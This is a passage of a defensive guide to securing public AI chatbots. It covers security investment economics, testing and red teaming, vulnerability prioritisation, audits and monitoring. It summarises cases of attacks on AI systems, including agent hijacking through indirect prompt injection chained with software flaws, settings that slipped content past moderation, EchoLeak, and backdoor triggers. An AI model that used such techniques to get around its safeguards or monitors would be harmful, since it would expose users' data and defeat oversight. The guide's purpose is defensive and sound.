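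The British government consulted on the code in 2024 and received 123 responses. Some opponents of its approach wanted compulsory requirements immediately. Asked whether the draft gave organisations enough detail, 45% said yes, 32% said no and 23% didn't know. Its *Government response on AI cyber security* (2025) calls the 45% a majority, though it was only the largest group. Ministers put the extra detail in the separate guide because they did not want the code to be prescriptive.

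### How much to spend beyond the baseline

Once the baseline is in place, the operator has to decide how much more protection to buy. In 2002, Gordon and Loeb, in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, proposed a simple model for this decision. It uses three quantities:

- **v** is the probability of a breach with the present defences.
- **L** is the loss if a breach happens.
- **z** is the extra amount spent on security.

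A function S(z, v) gives the probability of a breach after the extra spending. The spending prevents an expected loss of [v − S(z, v)]L, so the best choice of z makes the following as large as possible:

[v − S(z, v)]L − z

As an example with invented numbers, suppose v is 0.4 over the coming year and L is £1 million, so the expected loss is £400,000. Suppose also that S = v/(az + 1), where a measures how effective each pound is and equals 0.00002 per pound. The first pounds reduce S the most because they pay for the easiest improvements.

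An extra pound is worth spending as long as it reduces the expected loss by more than £1. The reduction from one more pound is avL/(az + 1)², so the best level of spending is where this equals 1. Here avL is 8, so az + 1 must be the square root of 8, or about 2.83. Solving for z gives about £91,400.

| Extra spending | Probability of a breach | Remaining expected loss | Spending plus remaining loss |
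|---|---|---|---|
| £0 | 40% | £400,000 | £400,000 |
| £10,000 | 33% | £333,300 | £343,300 |
| £50,000 | 20% | £200,000 | £250,000 |
| £91,400 | 14% | £141,400 | £232,800 |
| £150,000 | 10% | £100,000 | £250,000 |
| £200,000 | 8% | £80,000 | £280,000 |

The best amount to spend is about 23% of the original expected loss, which leaves a 14% chance of a breach. Raising spending to £200,000 would reduce that chance to 8%, but the extra £108,600 would prevent only about £61,400 of expected loss. If the original expected loss had been under £50,000, even the first pound of extra spending would have prevented less than a pound of loss.

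### The 37% ceiling

Gordon and Loeb found that, for the two families of functions they studied, the best spending never exceeds 1/e of the expected loss, or about 37%. This ceiling comes from the case where every pound removes the same fraction of the remaining breach probability, so that S = ve^(−kz). The best spending is then ln(kvL)/k. If x = kvL, this is ln(x)/x of the expected loss, a share that peaks at 1/e when x = e (about 2.718). With the function in the example above, the share never exceeds 25%.

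*Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) credits Baryshnikov and Lelarge with independently proving that the ceiling holds whenever S is log-convex, meaning that each extra pound removes no larger a fraction of the remaining probability than the pound before it. The model also assumes that v and L are fixed and that the organisation cares only about its average loss.

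The ceiling does not always hold. In *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment* (2006), Willemson constructed a function that met Gordon and Loeb's original conditions but could require spending up to 50% of the expected loss. Willemson later argued in *Extending the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment* that those conditions also lacked a rule for how the remaining vulnerability should depend on the starting vulnerability.

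Ordinary purchases can also exceed the 37% ceiling. Suppose the only useful defence is to rebuild the chatbot's login system for £300,000, which would cut the probability of a breach from 40% to 4%, and that spending less would achieve nothing. The rebuild prevents £360,000 of expected loss, so it is worth buying even though it costs 75% of the original £400,000 expected loss. Many security projects are all-or-nothing like this, so an operator should not reject one merely because it costs more than 37% of the expected loss.

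### Losses that fall on other people

Farrow (2016), in *Defining Losses in the Gordon and Loeb Model*, describes L as the loss to the firm. For a public chatbot, this definition can leave out most of the harm. If a thief publishes tenants' conversations with a council's chatbot, the council's loss includes the cost of lawyers and repairs, but not the harm to a tenant who may have to move house to escape a violent former partner.

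Suppose a breach in the worked example would cost the tenants £1 million on top of the council's own £1 million. Counting both losses raises the best spending from about £91,400 to £150,000 and lowers the remaining probability of a breach from 14% to 10%. The £150,000 is 37.5% of the council's own expected loss, slightly above the supposed ceiling. A council that counted only its own losses would spend too little and could use the model to justify doing so.

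The legal tests partly correct this. The GDPR covers risks to people, and NIS2 includes effects on society. NIS2 also requires an organisation's managers to approve its security measures and allows them to be held liable for infringements, which gives them a personal reason to care about other people's losses. EN 304 223 is weaker here because it directs operators to consider cost and their "corporate risk tolerance" when choosing controls. An operator should not use its tolerance for its own financial losses to justify exposing its users to risk.

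A tenant's safety is hard to price, and a low figure could make a dangerous system look acceptable. For harms like this, the council can set a limit that it will not relax to save money, such as never letting the chatbot retrieve another tenant's address. It can still use money to compare the defences that meet the limit.

### Rare disasters

Because the model relies on expected loss, its best spending is £91,400 for both a 40% chance of losing £1 million and a 0.4% chance of losing £100 million. An organisation that spent this much to guard against the £100 million loss would still have a 0.14% chance of suffering it, and the loss might bankrupt the organisation.

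This follows from assuming that the organisation is risk-neutral, as *Coordination in Network Security Games* (2012) states explicitly. Attacks that come close together make the problem worse, because an organisation that could afford one breach may not be able to afford three in a month. *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (2025) extends the model to such attacks.

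An operator can also set an impact ceiling, the largest loss it will allow any single failure to cause, however unlikely that failure seems. For example, the council could delete conversations after 30 days, so that one theft could not expose ten years of them.

### When the inputs are guesses

Colorado State University's lecture slides *Gordon-Loeb Models* note that Gordon and Loeb derived the model without using any data. Nobody can look up the value of *a* for a chatbot, and *v* is also hard to estimate.

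In the worked example, moderate errors add little to the council's total cost. If each pound is half as effective as the council thought, it should have spent £100,000 instead of £91,400, and the error adds about £400. If the true probability of a breach is 80% instead of 40%, the error adds about £24,000 to the £350,000 total under the best choice. A tenfold error is more serious. If the true probability is 4%, the council should have spent nothing extra, and it wastes about £66,000.

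This helps a little, but the shape of the function is also a guess. The original model also leaves out how real attackers respond to defences. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* adds an attacker who chooses a strategy, and finds that the defender's best spending is generally well above Gordon and Loeb's figure. The best spending can also jump as the starting vulnerability changes. A single precise answer is therefore not credible, and the model is more useful for checking whether a proposed budget is far too small or too large, and for showing which guesses affect the decision.

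### Defences that overlap

Adding up the benefits of separate defences exaggerates what they achieve together. Suppose attacks on an agent are expected to cause £100,000 of losses a year. A detector alone would prevent £80,000 of this, and tighter permissions alone would prevent £90,000. Together they can't prevent £170,000. Once the permissions are in place, the detector can save at most £10,000, so it is not worth buying for £20,000.

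Two defences can also fail on the same attacks. If each stops 80% of attacks, together they stop 96% when their failures are independent, but still only 80% when they miss exactly the same attacks. EchoLeak got past three safeguards in Microsoft's Copilot, which is a reason not to assume independence. The assessor should estimate how much each defence adds to those already in place, starting with the baseline.

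### Costs to usefulness and privacy

Some of the largest drawbacks of a defence are not financial, such as blocking legitimate users. Suppose the housing chatbot receives 200,000 ordinary messages and 500 attacks a year, and a detector blocks 90% of the attacks and 1% of the ordinary messages. It would stop 450 attacks and turn away 2,000 legitimate messages. If the chatbot has no tools or private data, the attacks would have done little damage, and the detector could easily make the service worse overall. For an agent that can change tenancy records, blocking 2,000 legitimate messages might be acceptable, especially if the tenants who sent them can quickly reach a person.

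Defences can also conflict with privacy. Requiring everyone to log in may deter a tenant who wants advice about leaving a violent partner. Deleting conversations quickly reduces what a thief can steal, but also removes evidence the council might need to investigate an old attack. The council should weigh these burdens alongside the financial cost and look for a compromise that reduces them. For example, it could let people ask general questions anonymously and require a login only when they want to see or change a record.

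### Deciding not to deploy

The Gordon-Loeb model only calculates how much to spend on protecting a system, so it leaves out the option of withdrawing the system, which can be better. In Gordon and Loeb's second family of functions, S = v^(az + 1), very vulnerable systems are extremely expensive to protect. If L and a stay as before, the best spending is about £304,000 when the starting probability of a breach is 90%, but zero when it is 95%, because extra security then costs more than it saves. Leaving the system running at 95% would mean an expected loss of £950,000, so the operator should withdraw it unless its benefits are larger than that.

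An operator should also refuse a use if the remaining risk is intolerable, even when the expected benefits look greater than the expected losses. EN 304 223 warns that AI systems will still carry a higher risk after an operator has applied controls, and it requires the security assessment to be part of the decision whether to create a system. An assessment is unlikely to stop a project if it begins after the council has signed a contract and announced a launch date.

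An organisation can usually remove a risky function and keep the rest of the system. Suppose the council wants its chatbot to be able to change the bank account that receives a tenant's housing benefit. A successful attack could leave a family without money for food, and the person affected may not be the one using the chatbot. The council could leave that task to trained staff and let the chatbot explain how to request a change.

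Refusing a use also has drawbacks. If the council withdrew the whole chatbot, some tenants would wait longer on the phone, and the staff who answered would also make mistakes and sometimes fall for fraud. A fair assessment compares the chatbot with the service tenants would get instead. However, an attack that works on the chatbot may affect hundreds of accounts before anyone notices, while a deceived member of staff usually changes only one.

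### Permissions or detection

Limiting what a system can do often protects it better than improving its ability to recognise attacks. If a detector misses 2% of attempts and the misses are independent, an attacker who tries 100 times has an 87% chance of getting at least one past it. If the server never releases one tenant's records to another, manipulating the model won't expose them, however many times the attacker tries.

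Tight permissions also limit the damage from a backdoor, and they may cost very little if the system never needed the access they remove. ETSI requires them as a baseline, and it also requires developers to manage the risk from unused functions, such as image processing in a text-only chatbot. An operator should normally remove unnecessary access before paying for a better detector.

Restricting permissions doesn't prevent false answers, however, and some systems can't do their job without broad access. A fraud investigator's assistant, for example, has to search many people's records. Its operator may need strong detection and human approval, or may have to give up using AI for this task.

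Permissions also don't stop an attacker from misusing access that the system legitimately needs. Suppose an agent can pay refunds of up to £50 each without approval. An attacker who triggers 2,000 refunds of £50 takes £100,000 without exceeding the limit. The operator could cap the daily total at £1,000, but that might delay genuine refunds on a busy day. If the operator can't accept that delay, it needs a way to notice an unusual run of payments and stop them quickly.

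## Security testing, scanning and audits: what each can show

A £1,000 daily cap on refunds protects a council only if the software enforces it. The council could try to exceed the cap in a test copy of the system, ask a programmer to read the code, or ask an auditor to compare last year's payments with the rule. Each check can miss a problem that another would find. A supplier may call any of them "security testing", so a buyer has to find out which one the supplier means.

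### Five activities and the questions they answer

| Activity | Question | Who does it, and when | Evidence it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability scanning | Does the system contain flaws already listed in public catalogues? | The operator or its hosting company, with automatic tools; continuously | A dated list of components and matching flaws |
| Model-file scanning | Could opening this file run hidden code? | Whoever downloads the model, before opening it | A pass or a warning for that exact file |
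| Penetration test | Can an intruder get in, and how far? | Outside specialists; before launch, then usually once a year | A report on the routes they tried and the ones that worked |
| Red teaming | Can someone make the system misbehave? | People who know how to attack models; before launch and after changes to the model, prompt or tools | Records of the attacks, with success rates |
| Audit | Do the promised controls exist, and do they work? | Someone who neither built nor runs the controls; on a fixed cycle | Findings backed by records and interviews |

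A vulnerability scanner compares the software on a machine with catalogues of known flaws. Most entries have a CVE number, an identifier from the public Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures list. The scanner would detect an outdated database program, but not the missing ownership check in the housing chatbot, because that mistake is in the council's own code and no catalogue lists it. It would probably have missed Eurostar's unverified conversation numbers for the same reason.

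Model-file scanners look for malware that would run when somebody opens a downloaded model. In one of his examples, Sotiropoulos has a company run such a scan on a poorly documented fraud-detection model and also test whether deceptive inputs can fool it. (The backdoor scanners described earlier are different tools.)

Penetration testers work within an agreed scope, such as the chatbot's website and server but not the payroll system. Sotiropoulos suggests widening an organisation's annual penetration test to cover AI threats, for example prompt injection through uploaded PDFs. This is a sensible way to save money for a council that already pays for an annual test, provided the testers have the skills to test AI systems. Kressel and colleagues warn that assessors whose criteria come from conventional systems may overlook threats specific to AI.

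A red team might test the housing chatbot without breaking in, by using it as any tenant would and trying to make it reveal details of a neighbour's repairs or give false advice about eviction.

### Testing the model and the software together

*From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) argues that using separate teams to test an organisation's ordinary software and its model fails to imitate real attackers, who target the weakest part of a system whether or not that part is AI.

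US government tests of ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that carries out tasks on websites for its user, support this argument. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, worked on the tests with OpenAI in July 2025. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025), the CAISI team found two conventional software flaws and at first thought them useless to an attacker because other protections would block their use. The team then combined the flaws with agent hijacking, CAISI's term for indirect prompt injection against an agent, and got past those protections about half the time.

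The combined attack could have let an attacker control the computer systems the agent could access in that session and impersonate the user on other websites where the user had logged in. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

CAISI's team included specialists in conventional software and specialists in AI models. If the team had tested only the software, it might have recorded both flaws as harmless, and if it had tested only the model, it might have got it to follow a planted instruction without realising how much an attacker could gain.

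Most of the detail comes from OpenAI, which had an interest in making the collaboration look good. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) confirms that the work led to security improvements but gives no figures. OpenAI doesn't report how many attempts the 50% is based on, so the true rate could be quite different. That hardly changes the conclusion, since an attack this harmful would be serious even if it worked one time in twenty.

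Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, with far more access than an attacker would have. OpenAI gave AISI unreleased prototypes, models with some restrictions removed and the written reasoning of the models that monitor for misuse, and switched off the system that bans suspicious accounts. AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports, some describing settings that let harmful content in or out without triggering moderation. It found these settings by testing the complete product.

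When testers with privileged access find no successful attack, the result is more convincing because they failed despite their advantages. Privileged access can also make a successful attack less alarming. Towards the end of the testing of OpenAI's moderation system, developing an attack that beat the whole system would have set off many warnings, so OpenAI would probably have banned an outsider who tried.

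Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (May 2026) reported that CAISI would also test models from Google, Microsoft and xAI before release. Councils that rent these models benefit from such tests. But CAISI's testers won't have seen a council's documents, tools and permissions, so each council still has to test its own chatbot.

### What a clean result proves

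Suppose a red team makes 300 attempts to extract another tenant's details from the housing chatbot, and all of them fail. If each attempt independently had the same probability p of success, the chance of 300 failures would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰. With p at 1%, this is about 4.9%, so a success rate above 1% would produce 300 failures less than one time in twenty. Statisticians call 1% the 95% upper bound on p. For any large number of failed attempts n, the bound is roughly 3/n.

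| Attempts, all failed | 95% upper bound on the success rate | Expected successes in 1,000 attempts at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 95 |
| 100 | 3.0% | 30 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 10 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1 |

The true rate may be far below the bound, or even zero. But if attackers made 1,000 such attempts a month, 300 clean tests would be compatible with ten of them succeeding. That may be acceptable for a chatbot that can only cause embarrassment, but not for one that can reveal where a tenant lives.

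The bound also depends on the attempts being independent. If the testers wrote 30 versions of each of ten ideas, and all the versions of an idea succeed or fail together, they have effectively made ten attempts, and the upper bound is about 26%.

Testers should try promising attacks more than once, because a model's output varies. *Agent Security RFI* contrasts ordinary software, which gives the same output for the same input, with agents, which nobody can test exhaustively. An attack that works one time in twenty has a 95% chance of failing on a single try.

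Adaptive attackers are a bigger problem for the calculation. The bound covers only attempts like the testers' own, but a determined attacker learns from each failure, which is how Nasr and colleagues raised a reported 2% success rate to 96%. If one new attack in a hundred succeeds, somebody who tries a hundred has a 63% chance of finding at least one that works. They may then be able to reuse it all month, which could turn the ten successes into several hundred.

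Replaying old attacks gives particularly weak evidence that a model is secure. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that in the Gray Swan contest, attacks that beat the more robust models tended to work on the less robust ones, but not the other way round. If a supplier tests its new model only with attacks that beat a weaker one, and they all fail, that is little evidence that the new model would withstand attacks written for it.

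The bound can be correct but irrelevant to a backdoor. Suppose the trigger is one of the 125 trillion three-word phrases mentioned earlier. A million tests would show that random phrases rarely cause problems, but an attacker who knows the trigger would use that exact phrase.

No similar formula applies to a scan or a penetration test, because there is no count of comparable attempts. A clean vulnerability scan means that nothing matched the scanner's catalogue of known vulnerabilities that day, and a clean penetration test means that these testers didn't get in within the available time and agreed scope. The testers' report is much more useful if it also lists what they tried and what they had no time to try.

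### Finding flaws faster than people can check them

AI models can now search program code cheaply for flaws, including ones not listed in any catalogue. The UK Government's *When AI Leaves the Lab* describes a 2026 pilot run by the Government Cyber Coordination Centre, a partnership between the NCSC and DSIT. For a month, teams from nine government organisations met weekly and used frontier models to examine already published government code. They produced 407 findings for £13,000 in AI fees, or about £32 each.

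The teams chose their own methods. One passed the code through six AI stages, each challenging the previous stage's conclusions, and then had a person check every line. Another started with conventional scanners, then used models to follow up the leads and combine separate weaknesses into possible attack routes. Unlike the conventional scanners, the models could trace a problem across several connected services. A search like this could plausibly find the housing chatbot's missing ownership check.

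One critical flaw was in the automation supporting an important digital service. An outsider could have made it run a command of their choice by posting a comment on a proposed code change, and might then have obtained passwords and altered other code. The organisations fixed all the critical weaknesses and found no evidence that anyone had exploited any of the 407.

Checking and repair were the bottleneck. AI agents reported possible flaws far faster than people could confirm them, and confirmed flaws then joined the ordinary repair queue. If each finding took two hours to check, at £50 an hour (both figures are invented), one person would need about 22 weeks to check all 407, at a cost of £40,700. That is three times the AI fees and doesn't include repairs.

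The pilot is good evidence that these searches find real flaws at low cost. It is weaker evidence of how complete the searches are, because the UK Government gives no figures for false alarms or missed flaws. Some of the 407 were already known and covered by other defences. A small council could start with the code the public can reach, and search only as much of it as its staff can follow up.

Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which uses AI to find flaws in other organisations' software, may have a similar problem on a much larger scale. Garrity (2026), in *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, traced 126 published CVEs to the project's 23,019 reported findings. Anthropic's public ledger opened in May with 1,611 entries, and Garrity found that it had not grown since, even though more than 150 findings had passed their disclosure deadline. Some findings are probably being withheld deliberately, since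 researchers usually keep a flaw private while its maintainer prepares a repair.

### Which flaws to repair first

Many organisations rank repairs by severity score, a number from 0 to 10 for how serious a flaw is in itself. This works poorly when there are too many severe flaws to repair quickly. *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that more than 100,000 CVEs, or publicly catalogued flaws, had been published that year by mid-November. Microsoft's October release alone covered 1,415 flaws, whereas its monthly releases before June covered about 100 each. Microsoft rated 85 of the 1,415 critical, but attackers had exploited only one of the 1,415, according to *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says* (Hinton, 2026).

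In the first half of 2026, Garrity's company, VulnCheck, identified 495 flaws that attackers were not previously known to have exploited. This is 1.4% of the number of flaws published in the same period, though some of the 495 were published earlier. *What exploited vulnerabilities have in common* (Tsarfaty and Begam, 2026) also finds that attacks concentrate on a small group of flaws.

The sources disagree about whether exploitation is growing as fast as disclosure. Hinton cites figures from Cisco's research unit Talos, in which published flaws rose 105% in a year while additions to the US government's list of exploited flaws rose 37%. *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (Woollacott, 2026) reports Google's finding that exploitation had grown by almost 100%. Talos and Google may be counting different things, and evidence of an attack can emerge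 months after a flaw becomes public. The case against ranking by severity alone holds either way, because Garrity's ratio was only 2.7% even at its peak in late 2023.

The few flaws that attackers do use need quick repair. The security company Rapid7 found that 71% of exploitation starts within a week of disclosure (Pogorelec, 2026, *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*). Garrity's median was much longer, at 80 days, presumably because VulnCheck counted a different set of flaws. Even so, 23% of his cases showed signs of exploitation by the day of publication. Organisations are meanwhile taking longer to repair flaws. Tenable's *Key findings from the Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026) reports that the median repair time rose from 32 days to 43, and that 31% of breaches began with an exploited flaw.

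In June 2026 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, CISA (2026), ordered federal agencies to rank repairs by risk. Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk* lists four questions that determine the deadline:

- Can the public reach the system?
- Is the flaw on CISA's list of exploited flaws?
- Can an attacker automate every step of the attack?
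- Would the attacker gain partial or total control?

The deadlines for fixing flaws range from 3 to 60 days, and the least urgent flaws can wait for the next major upgrade. In some cases the agency must also check whether an attacker has already broken in. FedRAMP (2026), the US programme that approves cloud services for government, tells suppliers to assume that attackers can automate an attack unless there is evidence that they can't, and considers monthly scanning insufficient. A supplier can get more time to fix a flaw by making it unreachable from the internet.

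Agencies must meet the directive's deadlines from 7 December 2026, but CISA was already setting short deadlines before then. *Federal agencies have until Thursday to fix website security flaws* (DiMolfetta, 2026), published on Tuesday 27 October, describes flaws that could let hackers take over government web servers without a password. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Orders Agencies to Patch by Risk, Not Severity*, practitioners support the directive's aim but doubt that agencies can carry it out.

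The four questions need some adjustment for a public chatbot. A mistake in the council's own code will never appear on CISA's list, so its absence from the list is no comfort. The question about control also concerns the machine, whereas the council should ask what could happen to tenants. It might rank four findings like this:

| Finding | Exposure | Possible harm | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaw in the website's publishing system | Public; attackers already exploit it | False information on any page, and in the chatbot's answers | Repair within three days and check for a break-in |
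| Missing ownership check in the chatbot | Public; easy to automate; on no list | Exposure of tenants' addresses | Switch off saved conversations today; repair within three days |
| Flaw scoring 9.8 in a staff reporting tool | Internal; no known attacks | Control of one isolated machine | Repair at the next upgrade |
| Jailbreak that produces rude poems | Public; easy to repeat | Embarrassment | Retest with the next model |

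The publishing system belongs at the top because the chatbot answers from its pages and Garrity found that a third of the 495 newly exploited flaws were in systems of this type. Another 28 were in AI products. Attackers of LangFlow, a tool for building AI applications, stole credentials and installed cryptocurrency-mining software.

A flaw doesn't need to be repaired sooner just because AI found it. Garrity could confirm attacks on 14 of 1,061 such flaws (1.3%), about the same as the overall ratio. But the ChatGPT Agent tests are a reason to be careful about postponing repairs. Before doing so, the council should ask what somebody could do with the flaw if they had also hijacked the model.

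### What auditors examine

Auditors check whether an organisation does what it has promised, including whether it carries out its tests and acts on the results. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, publishes a toolkit for auditing AI systems. For each control, the ICO's *Information security and integrity* describes the risk of not having it and ways to meet the regulator's expectations. One control is that the organisation keeps AI development separate from the rest of its network, with evidence that staff respect the separation. A written policy would satisfy the first requirement but would not show that staff follow it, so an auditor might also look at network settings and access records.

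An audit can cover less than a buyer assumes. A supplier bidding to host the council's chatbot could cite an audit it passed that covered only its office network. Reviewers also vary in how independent they are. The ICO expects at least one person reviewing a program's code to be someone other than its author, and it recommends independent internal reviews as well as external ones. An outside auditor is more independent than a colleague, but the organisation under review usually chooses and pays them.

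Auditors also rarely examine every record. Suppose a large supplier fails to close the accounts of 5% of departing employees, and an auditor checks 25 departures at random. The chance of finding no failures is 0.95²⁵, or about 28%. The formula for failed attacks applies here too, and 25 clean records give an upper bound of about 11% on the failure rate. This bound is more reliable in an audit than in red teaming because the records don't change in response to the auditor, but it doesn't hold if the supplier chooses which records the auditor sees.

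Audit results also go out of date. The ICO expects organisations to look for new security risks whenever they change the software, and an AI system may change much more often than it is audited.

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, covers AI management systems, meaning the policies, responsibilities and routines an organisation uses to manage its AI. An outside certification body reads documents, interviews staff and samples records before issuing a certificate. Certificates normally last three years, with a smaller audit each year. The certificate covers how a supplier manages its AI, not how any particular model behaves, so the supplier may replace its model several times in that period and stay certified.

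### Whether certification lowers risk

The argument for certification is that it reduces neglect, which causes many breaches, such as when nobody repairs a flaw or closes an account. A management system makes particular people responsible for this work, and an outside auditor checks that they do it. A supplier that might lose its certificate, and contracts with it, has a reason to keep up the work between audits, so it should suffer fewer breaches than it would without the certificate.

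The main objection to certification is that a certificate shows that a supplier followed a process, not that its system resists attack. A supplier could identify prompt injection as a risk, accept it and record the decision correctly. It might then pass its audit even if outsiders could hijack its agent half the time. Comparing breach rates at certified and uncertified companies wouldn't settle whether certification improves security, because careful companies may be more likely to seek it.

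Defenders of certification can reply that a test result applies to one version of a system, while the supplier's processes affect every later version. In the UK pilot, the hard part was checking and repairing flaws, which depends heavily on management. OpenAI could fix the ChatGPT Agent flaws in a day because somebody was ready to receive the report and act on it. Because Eurostar lacked a process for this, it lost track of the report it received.

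This reply is convincing about neglect but not about prompt injection, which can succeed even against a well-managed company. A certificate is modest evidence that a supplier will maintain its systems properly, but it shows almost nothing about how the supplier's model responds to hostile text. If a chatbot has no access to tools or private data, the council might reasonably accept a certificate and run a few tests of its own. If an agent can pay refunds, the council should insist on seeing the results of test attacks.

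A supplier's statement that it follows the UK's AI security code is weaker evidence than a certificate, unless someone independent has checked it. Sotiropoulos's guide to the code does not explain how to verify that an organisation meets each provision, because he regards that as a job for standards bodies.

### What to ask a model supplier

Kressel and colleagues observe that most organisations acquire models with "little or no method of determining the risks". Organisations can partly address this by asking the supplier specific questions, which make vague answers easier to notice.

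| Question | Useful answer | Weak answer |
|---|---|---|
| What exactly did you test? | The version, settings and safeguards that the council will use | "All our models" |
| How did the testers attack it? | With attacks adapted to this model, giving the number of attempts and the scenarios in which any succeeded | A high score on a fixed public test |
| Who were they, and what could they see? | An outside team with access to the safeguards | The supplier's own staff, with no details |
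| Did anyone attack the model and its software together? | Yes, including tools and logins | Two separate reports |
| What remains unfixed? | A list, with ways to limit the damage | "Nothing" |
| How long did your last serious repairs take? | The dates of the reports and the repairs | A target |
| How will you tell us about a new model? | A month's notice and a trial version | A note after the change |
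| What does your certificate cover? | Its scope, issuer, expiry date and unresolved findings | A logo |
| May we attack our own chatbot? | Yes, under agreed rules | No |

Sotiropoulos's guide supports several of these requests. It recommends that developers share their test findings with operators, and suggests they give at least a month's notice of model updates, with a preview for testing. It also says operators should repeat their evaluations on new releases. The council should therefore keep its red team's attacks and rerun them on the preview, along with some new ones.

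A large supplier may refuse to answer a small council. This leaves the council without evidence that the model is safe, although the refusal doesn't show that it is unsafe. The council could join with other councils to ask again, or choose a supplier that publishes more. If it goes ahead anyway, it should give the chatbot only the data and powers the council could tolerate an attacker having.

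## Monitoring and incident response

An operator that limits its chatbot's data and powers still has to detect misuse. Monitoring means watching a running system for signs of trouble, and incident response means limiting the harm and restoring normal service. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, says that most security teams have mature plans for ransomware or a stolen cloud account, but very few have a written plan for what to do if they discover that attackers have been using prompt injection against their AI assistant for three weeks.

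### What to record

A model's output varies, so an investigator can't reliably recreate an incident by asking the chatbot the same question again. The council has to keep a record made at the time. The *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), recommends logging most of the items below.

| Record | Attacks it can reveal | Example at the housing council |
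|---|---|---|
| Messages and answers | Direct prompt injection, jailbreaking, data extraction | A user asks in ten different ways for a neighbour's address |
| Retrieved passages and their versions | Retrieval poisoning, indirect prompt injection | Every answer with a wrong phone number came from the same page |
| Tool calls, with inputs and results | Hijacked agents, misuse of permissions | A chat about a broken boiler leads to requests for 40 tenancy records |
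| Changes to stored memory | Memory poisoning | A new note describes a company as a trusted source |
| Versions of the model, system prompt and document index | Tampering, or an update that weakened a defence | False answers began an hour after somebody edited the prompt |
| Refusals and failed permission checks | Probing for weaknesses | One account gets 80 refusals in an hour |
| Cost and number of messages per user | Resource exhaustion, model extraction | One network address uses a quarter of the day's budget |

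Each entry also needs a timestamp and an ID that links it to the rest of the conversation. A run of refusals shows that someone is looking for a weakness, but a successful attempt may not produce a refusal, so staff should also read the messages that follow them.

Logs are much less useful for identifying data poisoning, because they can show that a model behaved strangely but not that its training data was the cause. ETSI warns that developers are likely to discover poisoned data only after training, if at all. If an operator trains on conversations, CoSAI advises recording which user inputs went into the training data, so that an investigator can trace a suspicious example to its source.

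### How long to keep it

Conversation text is often the best evidence, but it is also the most harmful part of the log to leak. *Notion Customer Data Compromised in Fireworks AI Hack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that attackers broke into Fireworks AI, an AI supplier to the online notes and documents service Notion, and obtained chat transcripts from fewer than 1% of Notion workspaces. The breach was the second security incident that Fireworks AI had disclosed, according to *Fireworks AI Breach Exposes Notion AI Chat Transcripts* (Ofonagoro, 2026). Most of the transcripts were unattributable, which gives the people who wrote them some protection but could also make it harder to work out whom to warn.

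The GDPR lets organisations keep personal data only for as long as they need it for a stated purpose. It doesn't set a fixed period, so the council has to choose one and be able to defend it. Investigating attacks is a legitimate purpose, but it is unlikely to justify keeping every tenant's conversations for ten years.

The council could keep different records for different lengths of time. For example, it could delete the text of conversations after 30 days but keep tool calls, document versions and costs for a year. It could keep conversations under investigation for longer and let only a few people read them. If the council discovered an attack three months after it happened, it would no longer have the attacker's words, but it could still see whose records the chatbot had fetched. The records kept for a year are still personal data if they contain an account code, so they also need protection.

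*Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards* (Kovacs, 2026) describes an Anthropic system that combines automated monitoring for misuse with "zero data retention". This leaves less data to steal from the supplier. But an operator that chooses such a service can't expect the supplier to produce old transcripts after an attack, so it has to decide what evidence to keep itself.

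### Monitoring, blocking and measuring quality

Blocking stops a message or action before it can do harm, while monitoring alerts staff so that they can investigate. An operator can use the same detector for both but set it differently. If the detector blocks a harmless message, a tenant goes without an answer, but if it only sends an alert, staff lose just a few minutes checking it. The council can therefore set the detector to flag many more messages than it blocks. Alerts alone are not enough when the harm is immediate, since an attack like EchoLeak can finish before anyone reads the alert.

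Measuring quality means estimating how often the chatbot's ordinary answers are right, usually by checking a random sample. Random sampling is a poor way to find rare attacks. If 100 of 100,000 messages are hostile, a sample of 500 has only about a 39% chance of including any of them.

Quality checks can find attacks that a detector on users' messages would miss. For example, if someone has altered the payments page, tenants may receive the wrong number even though their questions are innocent. Microsoft recommends monitoring for unusual outputs and sudden increases in user reports, which could also reveal this kind of problem.

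### Why most alerts are false

Suppose the chatbot receives 100,000 messages a month, 100 of them hostile. A detector catches 95% of the hostile messages and wrongly flags 1% of the ordinary ones. It raises 95 true alerts and 999 false ones, so only about 9% of its alerts are real. If staff spend three minutes on each alert, they need about 55 hours a month, including 50 hours for false alerts.

The cause is the low base rate (the share of messages that are hostile). If 1,000 of the 100,000 messages were hostile, about 49% of the same detector's alerts would be real. A supplier that advertises "95% detection" without a false-alarm rate has therefore told the council very little about the workload.

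The council can reduce false alerts by combining the detector with a second signal, such as an account sending more than 30 messages in an hour. Suppose 60% of hostile messages and 2% of ordinary ones come from such accounts, and the two signals are independent within each group. The council could also ignore the wording of messages and raise an alert whenever the server refuses a request for another tenant's record. Suppose 40 of the hostile messages lead to such a request, as do five ordinary messages that trigger a programming mistake. All these figures are invented.

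| Rule for raising an alert | Attacks caught | Attacks missed | False alerts | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector flags the text | 95 | 5 | 999 | 9% |
| Detector flags the text and the account is very active | 57 | 43 | 20 | 74% |
| Either of these is true | 98 | 2 | 2,977 | 3% |
| Server refuses a request for another tenant's record | 40 | 60 | 5 | 89% |

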